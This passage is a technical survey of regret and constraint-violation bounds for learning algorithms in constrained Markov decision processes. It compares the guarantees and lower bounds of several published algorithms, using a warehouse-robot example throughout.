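In the tree problems, every learner whose signed violation is at most zero has regret of order at least √(SAH⁵K)/ζ. An algorithm by Liu and colleagues has no more regret than that on any CMDP, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner may exceed the cost limit by a total of about √(SAH³K), the algorithm's regret falls to √(SAH³K), however small the slack is. Regret of that order is unavoidable even without a constraint.

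### Planning with a price on cost

In each episode, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its past visits.
2. It adds a bonus to every reward and subtracts a bonus from every cost. After n visits to a state and action, the bonus is about √(V/n) + H/n, up to constants and logarithms. V is the variance, over the possible next states, of the estimated reward or cost still to come.
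3. It shifts the threshold from b to b + τ if small violations are acceptable, or to b − Δ if they are not.
4. It computes a nearly optimal policy for this estimated problem.
5. It follows that policy for one episode and counts the transitions.
6. It updates its estimate for a state, action and step only when the number of visits there has doubled, and the new estimate uses only the data since the last update.

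The bonuses make the learner's estimates optimistic. With high probability, the best feasible policy's estimated reward is at least its true reward and its estimated cost is at most its true cost, so the policy remains feasible in the estimated problem. If the learner chooses another policy, either that policy is good or its bonuses are large. When the bonuses are large, following the policy produces data that shrink them.

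The learner computes the policy using a multiplier λ on the cost. For a fixed λ, maximising reward minus λ times cost is an ordinary planning problem without a constraint. The learner solves it, raises λ if the resulting policy's cost is above the shifted threshold, lowers λ if the cost is below it, and repeats this for J rounds. It rounds each λ to a grid between 0 and a cap U. To run the final policy, the learner picks one of the J policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

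For example, suppose the warehouse robot from the first section already knows its environment and plans with the true threshold of 1/4. After each round, it changes the multiplier λ by 0.36 times the difference between the plan's cost and the threshold. λ starts at 0, where the best plan is to go fast everywhere. That plan's cost exceeds the threshold by 1/4, so λ rises by 0.09. This happens 12 times, until λ reaches 1.08. The best plan is then to slow down in every crowd, which has zero cost, so λ falls to 0.99. From then on, λ alternates between these two values. After 100 rounds, the robot has used the fast plan 56 times and the cautious plan 44 times, so the average cost is 0.28. After 1,000 rounds, it is 0.253.

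The penalty oscillates as it does in the algorithms that Müller and colleagues criticise, but here it does so while the robot is planning. On each delivery, the robot follows the average of all the plans, so it does not alternate between reckless and cautious deliveries.

Liu and colleagues assume a single constraint and known rewards and costs. The learner must also know K and the slack ζ in advance. The algorithm doesn't need a baseline policy, although the paper's survey of related work suggests it does.

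### Why earlier analyses lost factors of S and H

Suppose the learner has tried an action n times and wants to predict the reward that will follow. Its error is

Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) × v(s′),

where P̂ and P are the estimated and true probabilities of the next state s′, and v(s′) is the estimated reward from there on. If the learner had fixed v before collecting the data, this would be the error of an ordinary average, at most of order H/√n. But it computes v from the same data. In the worst case, v is high at exactly those states that happen to be over-represented in the sample, and the error is of order H√(S/n).

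Suppose there are 100 equally likely next states and 10,000 visits. If v is H on a fixed half of the states and 0 elsewhere, the typical error is 0.005H. If v is instead H on exactly the states over-represented in the sample and 0 elsewhere, the error is about 0.04H.

According to Liu and colleagues, earlier analyses of CMDPs assumed this worst case. They also replaced v by its maximum, H, at every step. This is wasteful because the variances V along an episode are parts of the variance of a single total, which is at most H. They therefore add up to about H² per episode instead of H³. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of all the errors √(V/n) is at most

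√(sum of V) × √(sum of 1/n).

Over K episodes, the sum of V is of order H²K, and the doubling rule keeps the sum of 1/n to at most 2SAH log₂K. The square root of the product of these sums is √(SAH³K), up to logarithms. Replacing each V with H² would increase this to √(SAH⁴K), and the worst-case correlation would raise it to √(S²AH⁴K). Together, these changes would increase the result by a factor of √(SH), or about 11 for ten states and 12 steps. DOPE, an algorithm by Bura and colleagues for safe learning, has a regret bound of √(S²AH⁶K)/d, which exceeds √(SAH⁵K)/d by the same factor.

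Researchers had already avoided both losses in unconstrained problems, but their methods do not apply directly to constrained ones. Azar, Osband and Munos compare the estimated values with the best policy's values, which don't depend on the data. Their argument requires the best policy to be at least as good as the learner's from every state. In the warehouse, the best feasible policy drives fast through only half of the crowds, so from a crowded aisle it earns 1/2 on average, less than a policy that always drives fast.

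The MVP algorithm instead relies on planning backward from the last step. The estimated values at step h + 1 then depend only on data from later steps, so they are independent of the transitions observed at step h. This independence fails when a constraint applies to the whole episode. In the robot example, the probability of driving fast through a crowd should be 1/4 divided by the chance of meeting a crowd. The robot estimates that chance from data on the first aisle, so its plan for the second aisle depends on that data.

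With a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the plan for a crowd depends only on whether the multiplier is below 1. The multiplier still depends on all the data, but it can take only finitely many values on the grid, so one can prove the error bound for all of them at once. This adds only the logarithm of the number of values. The doubling rule similarly limits the learner to about log₂K different estimates for each state, action and step, whereas updating after every visit would make the number of possible histories exponential in K.

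The published argument has a gap here. The bonuses depend on the policy through V, but Liu and colleagues treat them as fixed when they solve for the policy backward. If the bonuses change with the policy, the best decision at a late step can again depend on earlier transitions. A simpler bonus of order H/√n would not depend on the policy, but these bonuses add up to √(SAH⁴K), which is larger by a factor of √H. The bounds below are the ones the paper states.

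### Regret and violation that do not depend on the slack

In the relaxed version of the algorithm, the learner raises the threshold by τ. This does not reduce the achievable reward, because every feasible policy remains feasible. The regret therefore consists of the estimation error, of order √(SAH³K), and the error from stopping the search for the Lagrange multiplier after J rounds. The signed violation has the same two sources plus Kτ, the total increase in the threshold over K episodes.

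The relaxation also keeps the Lagrange multiplier from becoming too large. In the estimated problem, the optimal multiplier is at most H divided by the slack. If the true slack is tiny, the multiplier could be very large, and the search would then need very many rounds. Raising the threshold by τ guarantees a slack of at least τ, so the optimal multiplier is at most H/τ.

Now let

τ = √(SAH³/K),

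so that Kτ = √(SAH³K). The following settings, derived from the paper's theorems, keep the search error at the same order:

- a price cap of U = 2H/τ
- J = 4H⁴/τ⁴ rounds
- a grid spacing of τ³/(4H³)

The search then adds at most 2τ per episode to the regret and 2τ²/H to the violation. Regret and signed violation are therefore both Õ(√(SAH³K)), and neither bound contains ζ.

The unconstrained lower bound rules out a smaller order of regret, however much an algorithm violates the constraints. The tree argument in the second section also rules out a smaller order of violation on a class that includes problems with no slack.

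These bounds are stated in episodes and don't cover computation. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12 and K = 3,456,000, τ is 0.1 and the settings require about 829 million rounds of planning. The learner needs a new plan only when its estimates change, which happens at most about 5,200 times. The grid has about 1.7 billion points, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 21.

The hidden logarithms are much larger. Liu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error contains the fifth power of ln(SAHK/δ) under the square root. In this example with δ = 0.01, even if the constant in front is 1, the bound takes about ten billion episodes to drop below HK, the most that any learner can lose. The theorems describe how the totals grow but are of little use for predicting them at realistic values of K.

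### Exchanging violation for regret

A learner whose net violation over all episodes must not exceed zero lowers the threshold by Δ instead. Following the most cautious policy with probability Δ/ζ, and the best feasible policy otherwise, meets the lower threshold and loses at most ΔH/ζ in reward per episode. Over K episodes, tightening the constraint therefore removes KΔ of violation and adds at most ΔHK/ζ to the regret.

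Together, these two effects give an upper curve for regret against violation, which the paper does not derive. Let E be the bound on the estimation and search errors combined, which is of order √(SAH³K) up to logarithms. Then

- signed violation ≤ E − KΔ
- regret ≤ E + ΔHK/ζ.

To stay within a violation budget v below E, the learner sets Δ = (E − v)/K, and so

regret ≤ E + (H/ζ)(E − v).

At v = 0, this is (1 + H/ζ)E. Since ζ is at most H, a learner can achieve zero signed violation with regret Õ(√(SAH⁵K)/ζ). This regret scales with K and ζ in the same way as Zuo and Stradi's √K/ζ lower bound for learners that are safe in every episode.

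The tightening must be smaller than the slack, since otherwise there might be no policy that meets the new threshold. Requiring Δ ≤ ζ/2 means K must be at least of order SAH³/ζ², the same condition as in the lower bound from the tree problems. In the example with a slack of 2, that is about 8,640 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The learner doesn't need the exact value of the slack ζ. When v = 0, the tightening is E/K, which contains no ζ, so the slack matters only for the cap on the Lagrange multiplier, which has to exceed H/(ζ − Δ). Given only a lower bound on the slack, the learner can use a higher cap and run more rounds of planning, which takes more computation but does not increase the order of the regret.

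The reward gained per unit of violation depends on the problem. Tightening the warehouse robot's threshold from 0.25 to 0.2 lowers its best reward from 1.75 to 1.70, a loss of 0.05, while the general bound ΔH/ζ allows a loss of up to 0.4. The loss per unit of tightening is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 1 in this warehouse and can be at most H/ζ = 8 for this horizon and slack.

In the tree problems, the rate is within a constant factor of H/ζ. The table compares the upper and lower curves. In the lower curve, F is the smallest worst-case violation that the tree argument allows when there is no slack. The comparison and the lower bounds in the first two rows are derived here because no published proof covers them.

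| Signed violation allowed | Regret of the algorithm | Lower bound on worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Õ(√(SAH⁵K)/ζ) | Ω(√(SAH⁵K)/ζ) |
| v, below F | E + (H/ζ)(E − v) | of order (H/ζ)(F − v) |
| E or more | Õ(√(SAH³K)) | Ω(√(SAH³K)) |

Both curves fall by about H/ζ for each unit of violation allowed, but they level off at different budgets. F is √(SAH³K) times a constant well below 1, while E is √(SAH³K) times a large constant and several logarithms. For budgets between F and E, the algorithm's guarantee can exceed the known lower bound by a factor of about H/ζ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

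The lower curve bounds the expected violation, while the algorithm's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. If δ = 1/(HK), runs where the guarantee fails add at most 1 to the expected violation.

### Logarithmic growth on a fixed problem

All these bounds describe the worst problem for each K. On a single fixed problem, the totals can grow much more slowly. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, study discounted CMDPs with a simulator. In each round, their learner samples each relevant state-action pair once and computes a new solution to the linear programme. Over N rounds, the total lost reward and total excess cost of these solutions both grow only like log N.

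Logarithmic regret normally requires a gap between the best choice and the next best. In a CMDP there is no such gap between policies, because changing the best policy's probabilities slightly gives another policy that is almost as good. Jiang and Ye instead compare the corners of the linear programme. There are finitely many, so the optimal value exceeds that of every suboptimal corner by at least some positive amount. After enough samples, the algorithm can identify which actions an optimal corner uses and which constraints determine it. It then only has to solve linear equations for the probabilities.

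The coefficients of these equations are still estimates. After n rounds their error is of order 1/√n, and these errors would accumulate to order √N if the learner only solved the equations each time. To prevent this, the learner tracks its remaining cost budget, lowering later targets when it overspends and raising them when it underspends. Suppose the robot plans 1,000 deliveries at an average cost of 0.25, for a total budget of 250. If it has used 156 after 600 deliveries, it has 94 left for the other 400, so its new target is 0.235 per delivery.

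Once the learner has identified the right corner, its lost reward is proportional to the budget it leaves unused (plus a similar term for errors in the transition equations). Keeping its total use close to the budget therefore controls both total regret and total violation. The method depends on counting violation with its sign, because it makes up for exceeding the budget in some episodes by using less in later ones.

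This does not contradict the √K lower bounds because the constant in front of log N depends on the problem. It contains the factor 1/g², where g is the smallest positive change in the optimal value when the learner rules out some actions or drops some constraints. Consider the busy warehouse from the third section, where the short route exceeds the limit by ε. Dropping the constraint there would raise the best reward from ζ/(2(ε + ζ)) to 1/2, so g is at most

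ε/(2(ε + ζ)).

For a million deliveries, ε is 0.000125. With ζ = 0.1, 1/g² is then at least about 2.6 million, which makes the logarithmic bound larger than the total reward available. If ε is fixed, the bound eventually becomes useful as K grows. But the lower-bound proof uses a different warehouse for each K, with ε = 1/(8√K), and across these warehouses 1/g² grows in proportion to K.

Jiang and Ye's learner needs on the order of log²(1/η)/η samples to get within η of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint, compared with 1/η² for worst-case methods. However, their bound grows much faster with the number of states S. Without constraints, it contains a factor of S⁴, compared with S in the best worst-case bound. For ten states, γ = 0.99, g = 0.1 and a smallest optimal occupancy of 0.01, their bound is the smaller of the two only when η is below about one billionth, ignoring constants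 and logarithms.

The result also does not bound the regret of a learner acting in a real environment, because the totals cover only the computed solutions and exclude the reward and cost of collecting data. When Jiang and Ye replace the simulator with real interaction, a separate exploration policy gathers the data, and they bound only the number of samples. They also assume that every state has an action with no cost. Their main theorem gives the totals as log(N)/N, apparently a misprint, since the introduction and the proof sketch both have log N. The theorem's inequality for costs also bounds the unspent budget instead of the excess, although the introduction claims a logarithmic bound on violation.

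### Unsafe episodes when the total is zero

A learner with zero signed violation may still exceed the threshold in many episodes. Suppose the excess in episode k without tightening would be √(SAH³/k), the rate at which the estimates improve. These excesses add up to about 2√(SAH³K), so the learner must tighten the threshold by 2√(SAH³/K) in every episode to cancel them. It then exceeds the true threshold in the first quarter of the run and stays below it for the rest. Its positive violation is √(SAH³K)/2. In the example with 3,456,000 episodes, 864,000 are unsafe, with a total excess of 172,800.

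*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that positive violation can even grow in proportion to K, as it does for the alternating robot in the first section. Liu and colleagues avoid this alternation by averaging the plans before each episode, but their theorems bound only the signed total.

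## Limits and algorithms when violations cannot be offset

When safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, a learner's losses over K episodes may be of order √K, even if every wrong choice is bad by a clear margin. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) proved this for positive regret and positive violation in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*. Signed totals, which allow offsetting, can grow as slowly as log K on such problems.

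### A boundary the learner can't locate

In a linear bandit, the learner picks a point x from a known polytope in each round and observes a noisy reward and cost, both linear in x with unknown coefficients. In Chen and colleagues' hard example, x is a number between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the cost ax must not exceed 1/4. The coefficient a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2 for some small κ. The best choice is x = 1/(4a), which is close to 1/2 in both cases.

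The best point of a linear programme is at a corner, and the corners here are 0, 1 and 1/(4a). The two wrong corners are easy to rule out, because x = 0 loses at least 0.4 in reward and x = 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. If the learner knew a, gaps of this size would let it keep its regret to order log²K. But it has to estimate a, so it doesn't know exactly where the third corner is.

Let m = 1/(2(1 − κ²)), a point between the two possible solutions. Any choice of x is on the wrong side of m for one of the two values of a:

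- If a is the larger value and x is at least m, the cost exceeds the limit by at least κ/4.
- If a is the smaller value and x is below m, the learner loses at least κ/2 in reward.

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the relative entropy between the two problems after K rounds is at most Kκ²/2. Setting κ = 1/√K makes this bound 1/2, so the learner cannot reliably tell which problem it faces. In one of them, it is therefore on the wrong side in at least half the rounds with constant probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the expected positive regret or the expected positive violation is at least √K/64 in one of the problems.

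After t rounds, the learner knows the corner's position only to within about 1/√t. Aiming too low loses reward and aiming too high breaks the limit, each in proportion to the error. Over K rounds, these errors add up to order √K. Signed totals can be much smaller because overshooting in one round cancels undershooting in another.

The two values of a depend on K, as in the earlier proofs, but the √K rate doesn't require this. Suppose someone draws a at random between 0.4 and 0.6 before the first round. In a late round t, the learner can't reliably distinguish a from a + 1/√t, so its average distance from the best x is at least of order 1/√t. The average total is therefore at least of order √K for every large K, even though the distribution of a doesn't depend on K.

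### The same limit in a CMDP with one state

The argument also applies to CMDPs. The derivation below uses a CMDP with one state and one step, which differs from the linear bandit only in what the learner observes.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short route, which earns a reward of 1, or stay in the depot, which earns 0 and has no cost. The short route blocks a loading crew, at a cost of 1, with probability p, where p is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2. The expected cost must not exceed 1/4. If the robot takes the route with probability x, its expected reward is x and its expected cost is px. These are the reward and cost of the linear bandit, with p in place of a.

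The robot learns about p only when it takes the route. Each trip adds about 2κ² to the relative entropy, and there are at most K trips. With κ = 1/(2√K), the total is about 1/2, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs by at most about 1/2 between the two problems. In one of them, the robot is therefore on the wrong side of m in at least half its deliveries with a probability of about 1/4 or more. Each such delivery adds at least κ/4 to one of the two totals, which gives an expected loss of about

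(K/2) × (κ/4) × (1/4) = √K/64.

For a million deliveries, the best policy takes the short route with probability 49.975% in one problem and 50.025% in the other, and the bound is about 16. This loss is small, but it occurs even though the slack is 1/4, the largest the threshold allows, and the robot has a known policy with zero cost.

The difficulty arises because the best policy has to randomise. Chen and colleagues show that both positive totals can stay at order log²K if the learner must choose from a finite list of actions and is compared with the best safe action on that list. A robot limited to deterministic policies would quickly learn that the short route is unsafe on its own, but it would then stay in the depot and lose about 1/2 per delivery against the best randomised policy.

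### Tolerating a small excess

Both totals become much smaller if the operator ignores excesses up to some fixed ε. Chen and colleagues prove this for an algorithm called DOSLB, which uses optimistic estimates of both rewards and costs. In each round, it picks the point with the highest plausible reward among all those that could be safe given the data so far.

In the one-state example, DOSLB would assume the lowest plausible value of p and use the short route as often as that value allows. As long as its confidence interval contains the true p, the robot takes the route at least as often as the best policy does, so it has no regret. Its expected cost exceeds the limit by an amount that shrinks like 1/√t.

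With more coordinates, the learner may also choose the wrong corner, meaning a point where the wrong set of constraints is binding. It can do so only while its uncertainty about the chosen point is larger than a gap Ξ, which measures how unrewarding or unsafe the wrong corners are. For a problem with d coordinates, this happens in at most about d²log²K/Ξ² rounds. In all other rounds, the learner has the right corner in a slightly wrong position and earns at least as much as the best safe point. The resulting bounds are, up to constants,

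- positive regret: d²log²K/Ξ
- violation beyond ε: d²log²K/min(Ξ, ε).

The bounds require a mild condition on the constraints that bind at the best point, which rules out certain degenerate cases. The algorithm doesn't need ε as an input, and the second bound holds for every ε at once.

Suppose, for instance, that the excess in delivery t is 1/√t and the operator tolerates 0.01. From delivery 10,000 onwards, every excess is within the tolerance. The amounts above 0.01 add up to about 100, however many deliveries the robot makes. Without the tolerance, the total after a million deliveries would be about 2,000.

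DOSLB's full positive violation is of order √K, so the algorithm meets the lower bound with nearly all of its loss coming from violation. This split doesn't contradict the √K lower bound on regret from unconstrained problems, because Ξ shrinks as K grows in the problems used to prove that bound.

Chen and colleagues also simulated DOSLB on a two-dimensional problem for 10,000 rounds. It had almost no regret in most of the 30 runs and a total violation of about 800. A cautious algorithm that started from a known safe point never broke the limit but lost more than 7,000 in reward.

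DOSLB also works for CMDPs with one state, because the reward and cost of an action sampled from a policy are noisy observations of that policy's average reward and cost. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds hold when the learner must also estimate transitions.

### Planning optimistically in every episode

Efroni and colleagues had already shown that a learner can keep both positive totals to order √K in any CMDP that has a feasible policy. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP computes the set of all transition probabilities that fit the data, the highest plausible rewards and the lowest plausible costs. It then jointly chooses a policy and transition probabilities from that set to maximise reward within the cost limit. It does this by solving a linear programme whose variables are the probabilities of being in state s, taking action a and moving to state s′ at each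 step.

If the true transition probabilities are in the set, the best feasible policy π⋆ is always one of the options. The predicted reward of the chosen policy πₖ is therefore at least R(π⋆), and its predicted cost is at most b. It follows that

- R(π⋆) − R(πₖ) ≤ predicted reward − R(πₖ)
- C(πₖ) − b ≤ C(πₖ) − predicted cost.

Both right-hand sides are prediction errors, and neither can be negative because the predictions are optimistic for every policy. The sum of the prediction errors therefore bounds the sum of the positive parts. For example, the best policy for the robot with two aisles earns 1.75. If OptCMDP predicts 1.80 for its chosen policy and that policy actually earns 1.72, the shortfall is 0.03 and the prediction error is 0.08. The argument doesn't rely on episodes offsetting each other or on Slater's condition.

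The theorem bounds both totals by Õ(√(SNH⁴K)), plus a term that doesn't grow with K, where N is the largest number of states to which any one action can lead. This bound appears to be missing a factor of A. In the tree problems of Domingues and colleagues, N is 2, so for large K the stated bound would fall below the lower bound of order √(SAH³K) once A is much larger than H. After n visits, the prediction error at one step is about H√(N/n), and adding up these errors gives √(SNAH⁴K). Since N is at most S, this is at most √(S²AH⁴K), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(SH).

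OptCMDP needs a lot of computation. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, each linear programme has about a billion variables. Efroni and colleagues reduce this to about a million in a second version, which uses the average observed transitions and adds bonuses to compensate for their errors. The bound for this version has the same leading term, but the term that doesn't grow with K is much larger, because the bonuses can push predicted values far outside their possible range and a linear programme has no simple way to cap them. With 10 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, that term rises from about 44,000 to 540 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

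### Making the multiplier settle down

Algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier need much less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed totals, because the policies oscillate. They left open the question of bounding the positive totals, which Müller and colleagues were the first to do for an efficient algorithm of this type.

They add two terms to the usual objective, both scaled by a parameter τ. The first rewards randomness in the policy, and the second penalises large multipliers. In the two-aisle warehouse, the robot's best plan then no longer switches abruptly when the multiplier λ passes 1. Its best probability of driving fast through a crowd is

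1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

For τ = 0.1, this is 50% at λ = 1 and 47.5% at λ = 1.01. Small changes in the multiplier now cause small changes in the policy, so the two can converge together.

The modified problem's solution differs slightly from the original's, so τ has to shrink as K grows. With several constraints, the proof also needs the cap on the multipliers to grow with K. A higher cap reduces one part of the violation but enlarges another, which is proportional to τ times the cap. Müller and colleagues choose τ of order K^(−1/7) and a cap of order K^(1/14), which makes both parts of order K^(−1/14) per episode. The totals over K episodes are then of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, times a polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ζ.

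For a million episodes, √K is 1,000, but K^(13/14) is about 373,000. The difference matters for bounding the number of unsafe episodes. Müller and colleagues point out that if the positive violation is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, a violation of √K allows at most 100,000 such episodes in a million. With K^(13/14), the bound is uninformative until K reaches 10²⁸, because it is larger than the total number of episodes.

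The algorithm does better in practice than this bound suggests. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps, the unmodified algorithm kept breaking the limit at intervals, while the modified one's oscillations died down. Müller and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand for these runs because, with the theorem's values, a benefit would have taken too many episodes to appear.

### Two values for the multiplier

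Stradi and colleagues reach √K with an algorithm called CPD-PO. After each episode, it sets the multiplier to 0 if the policy just played seems to meet the limit, and to (H + 1)/ζ if it doesn't, rather than adjusting it gradually. An existing policy-optimisation algorithm for problems without constraints then uses the penalised rewards to update the action probabilities state by state. That algorithm works even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, so sudden jumps in the multiplier don't harm it.

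With the larger value, every unsafe policy has a lower penalised reward than π⋆. As the first section showed, a policy that exceeds the threshold by e beats π⋆ by less than He/ζ in reward. Its penalty is (H + 1)e/ζ, so its penalised reward is below R(π⋆) by more than e/ζ. In the two-aisle warehouse, (H + 1)/ζ is 12. "Fast everywhere" earns 2 and exceeds the limit by 1/4, so its penalised reward is 2 − 12 × 1/4 = −1, compared with 1.75 for π⋆.

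A safe policy has no penalty and can't earn more than π⋆ either. Apart from estimation errors, the penalised reward is therefore at most R(π⋆) in every episode, so a good episode can't offset a bad one. The policy-optimisation algorithm's regret on the penalised rewards then bounds the positive regret. It also bounds the positive violation divided by ζ, since each unit of violation causes a shortfall from R(π⋆) of at least 1/ζ.

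For one constraint, the published bounds are

- positive regret: Õ(H³X√(AK)/ζ)
- positive violation: Õ(H³X√(AK)),

plus terms that don't grow with K. X counts a state separately for every step at which it can occur, so it can be as large as HS. In the notation used here, the bounds are then √(S²AH⁸K)/ζ and √(S²AH⁸K). The violation bound has no factor of 1/ζ because the penalised rewards are proportional to 1/ζ, which cancels the ζ gained from the argument above.

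CPD-PO matches the lower bounds' dependence on K but is far from matching their dependence on H. With 10 states and 12 steps, its violation bound is about 1,600 times √(SAH³K). It also requires the value of ζ in advance, and its multiplier becomes very large when the slack is small.

### Without Slater's condition

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) presents WC-OPS, an algorithm that does not use a multiplier. WC-OPS keeps a set of occupancy measures that could be feasible given the data so far. After each episode, it chooses a new point in this set that does well on recent rewards and is not too far from the previous point. Each policy meets the limit under optimistic estimates, so its true excess is at most an estimation error, as in OptCMDP.

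When costs come from a fixed distribution, the positive violation is of order HX√(AK) and the regret is of order HX²√(AK). If X = HS, these become √(S²AH⁴K) and √(S⁴AH⁶K), respectively. Neither bound contains ζ, and both hold even when no policy has a cost strictly below the threshold.

However, the regret bound is for signed regret. If rewards are fixed and there is some slack, positive regret is at most regret plus H/ζ times positive violation, so positive regret is also of order √K. With no slack, this inequality gives no bound, because it no longer limits how much reward a policy can gain from a small violation.

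OptCMDP already did not need Slater's condition, and it also bounds positive regret. WC-OPS has the advantage of allowing an adversary to choose the rewards. It also has a guarantee for adversarial costs, but only relative to a fraction of the best possible reward.

The violation theorem for WC-OPS has explicit constants, so one can calculate when its bound becomes informative. For ten states, two actions, 12 steps, one constraint and δ = 0.01, it takes about 600 million episodes for the bound to fall below HK, the largest possible violation.

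### A safety margin that shrinks over time

Zuo and colleagues use an algorithm, FlexDOME, to reduce positive violation to a nearly constant amount. It modifies the objective as Müller and colleagues do, but the parameter τ shrinks during the run. It also tightens the threshold by a margin that falls as t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number.

A constant margin, as in the algorithm of Liu and colleagues for zero signed violation, leaves early episodes unsafe, and later episodes must offset their violations. A shrinking margin can cover the error in each episode. In FlexDOME, the margin falls like t^(−1/6), as do the errors from estimation and from changes to the objective, up to logarithms. After an initial period, the margin covers these errors, and the violation stops growing except for logarithmic terms.

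The margin also makes the learner more cautious than necessary, which lowers its reward by up to H/ζ per unit of margin. Adding up t^(−1/6) over K episodes gives positive regret of order K^(5/6). For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000.

The initial period can be extremely long. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the margin in the theorem is

3.6 × √(H³B) × t^(−1/6),

where B is a constant that depends on the size of the problem. Suppose H = 12 and B is only 1. The margin is then about 150 at first and still about 15 after a million episodes, although no policy can have a cost above 12. No policy can meet a threshold tightened by that much.

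The proof counts the maximum loss of H for each of these early episodes, until the margin is at most ζ/2. With a slack of 2, this period lasts about 11 trillion episodes. In general, its length grows like H⁹B³/ζ⁶. The violation is therefore nearly constant in K, but the constant may be larger than the √K bounds of other algorithms for any realistic number of episodes. In experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001. With this smaller margin, FlexDOME had almost no violation in a setting with 20 states, five actions and five steps, while two algorithms without a margin kept accumulating violation.

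An algorithm can keep violation nearly constant without incurring regret of order K^(5/6). CV-OPS, which the next section describes, has signed regret of order √K and positive violation that doesn't grow with K. When rewards are fixed, the inequality used above for WC-OPS implies that CV-OPS's positive regret is also of order √K. FlexDOME's advantages are that its policies themselves converge, so the operator can keep using the latest one, and that each update takes little computation.

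### Comparison with the lower bounds

The table gives worst-case bounds for one constraint, omitting logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. The OptCMDP row includes the missing factor of A.

| Algorithm | Positive regret | Positive violation | Requires slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √(S²AH⁴K) | √(S²AH⁴K) | no |
| Müller and colleagues | K^(13/14) × polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ζ | K^(13/14) × polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ζ | yes |
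| CPD-PO | √(S²AH⁸K)/ζ | √(S²AH⁸K) | yes |
| WC-OPS | √(S⁴AH⁶K), signed regret only | √(S²AH⁴K) | no |
| FlexDOME | K^(5/6) × factors in S, A, H, 1/ζ | nearly constant in K | yes |
| Lower bound on a class that includes problems with no slack | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH³K) | – |

The lower bounds in the last row come from the tree problems in the second section.

For learners with almost no violation, the tree problems with a depot give a stronger lower bound on regret, √(SAH⁵K)/ζ. FlexDOME is the only algorithm in the table to which this bound applies for large K, and its regret guarantee exceeds the bound by a factor of order K^(1/3). The other guarantees allow a violation of at least order √(SAH³K), and when that much violation is allowed, the lower bound no longer contains the factor 1/ζ. The 1/ζ in CPD-PO's regret guarantee therefore comes from the algorithm or its analysis, and no known lower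 bound shows that it is necessary.

### Whether positive totals can reach √(SAH³K)

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps both signed totals within order √(SAH³K). If its positive totals had the same bound, they would match the lower bounds in the table in every quantity. The proof doesn't show this, because the algorithm's predictions are provably optimistic only for a policy fixed in advance.

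Let eₖ be the predicted reward of the policy in episode k minus its true reward. The best feasible policy is fixed, so its predicted reward is at least its true reward. The shortfall R(π⋆) − R(πₖ) is then at most eₖ plus a small planning error. Liu and colleagues bound the sum of the eₖ. But the learner chooses πₖ using the same data that determine the predictions, and the optimism lemma does not rule out a negative eₖ. If eₖ alternated between 0.1 and −0.1, the sum would stay near zero while the positive parts added up to K/20. The errors in predicted cost raise the same problem.

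One solution is to use predictions that are optimistic for every policy at once, as OptCMDP does. Liu and colleagues' argument that the variances in an episode add up to about H² should still apply. It would improve OptCMDP's bound to √(S²AH³K), leaving a gap of √S.

One could also keep the algorithm and extend its proof. The learner replans only when one of its estimates changes, which happens at most about SAH log₂K times. The policy and eₖ stay constant between changes, so the run divides into that many blocks. The sum of the positive parts is then the sum of eₖ over the blocks where eₖ is positive.

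The proof already covers every possible history of updates, and the logarithm of the number of histories is of order SAH, up to logarithmic factors. Allowing any subset of the blocks multiplies this number by at most 2 per block, which adds a term of the same order to its logarithm. The bonuses and variances are never negative, so leaving out blocks cannot increase their sums. The bound on the positive parts should then also be of order √(SAH³K), and the same reasoning applies to costs.

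This is only a sketch of a proof, and it has the same gap as the published argument about bonuses that depend on the policy. With the simpler bonuses that avoid this gap, the same reasoning would give √(SAH⁴K) for both positive totals. That is √H times the lower bound, but it would still improve on OptCMDP by a factor of √S.

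## Algorithms that satisfy the constraint in every episode

A learner that must be safe in every episode has to overestimate costs. If no policy's true cost exceeds its estimated cost, any policy whose estimated cost is within the threshold is safe. OptCMDP instead plans with optimistic cost estimates, which let it exceed the threshold while it learns. The safe learner remains optimistic about rewards so that it tries new policies. In the first episodes, its estimates are too poor to certify any policy, so it uses the baseline policy, which is already known to be safe.

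### How often to play the baseline

Suppose the learner wants to try a candidate policy whose pessimistic cost w is above the threshold b. The baseline's cost is at most b − d. Before the episode, the learner chooses the baseline with probability λ and the candidate otherwise, then follows its choice for the whole episode. The expected cost is at most

λ(b − d) + (1 − λ)w.

This equals b when

λ = (w − b)/(w − b + d).

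For example, suppose the warehouse robot has a threshold of 1/4 and a margin of d = 0.05. Its best policy has a true cost of exactly 1/4, but the data so far are consistent with a cost of up to 0.30, so the robot has to play the baseline with probability 0.05/0.10 = 1/2. Once the upper estimate falls to 0.26, the probability is 1/6. With a margin of 0.25, the two probabilities would be 1/6 and about 4%. The best policy satisfies the constraint throughout, and the robot plays the baseline only because its data don't yet rule out a violation.

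Rearranging the formula shows where the factor 1/d in the regret comes from:

λ = (1 − λ)(w − b)/d.

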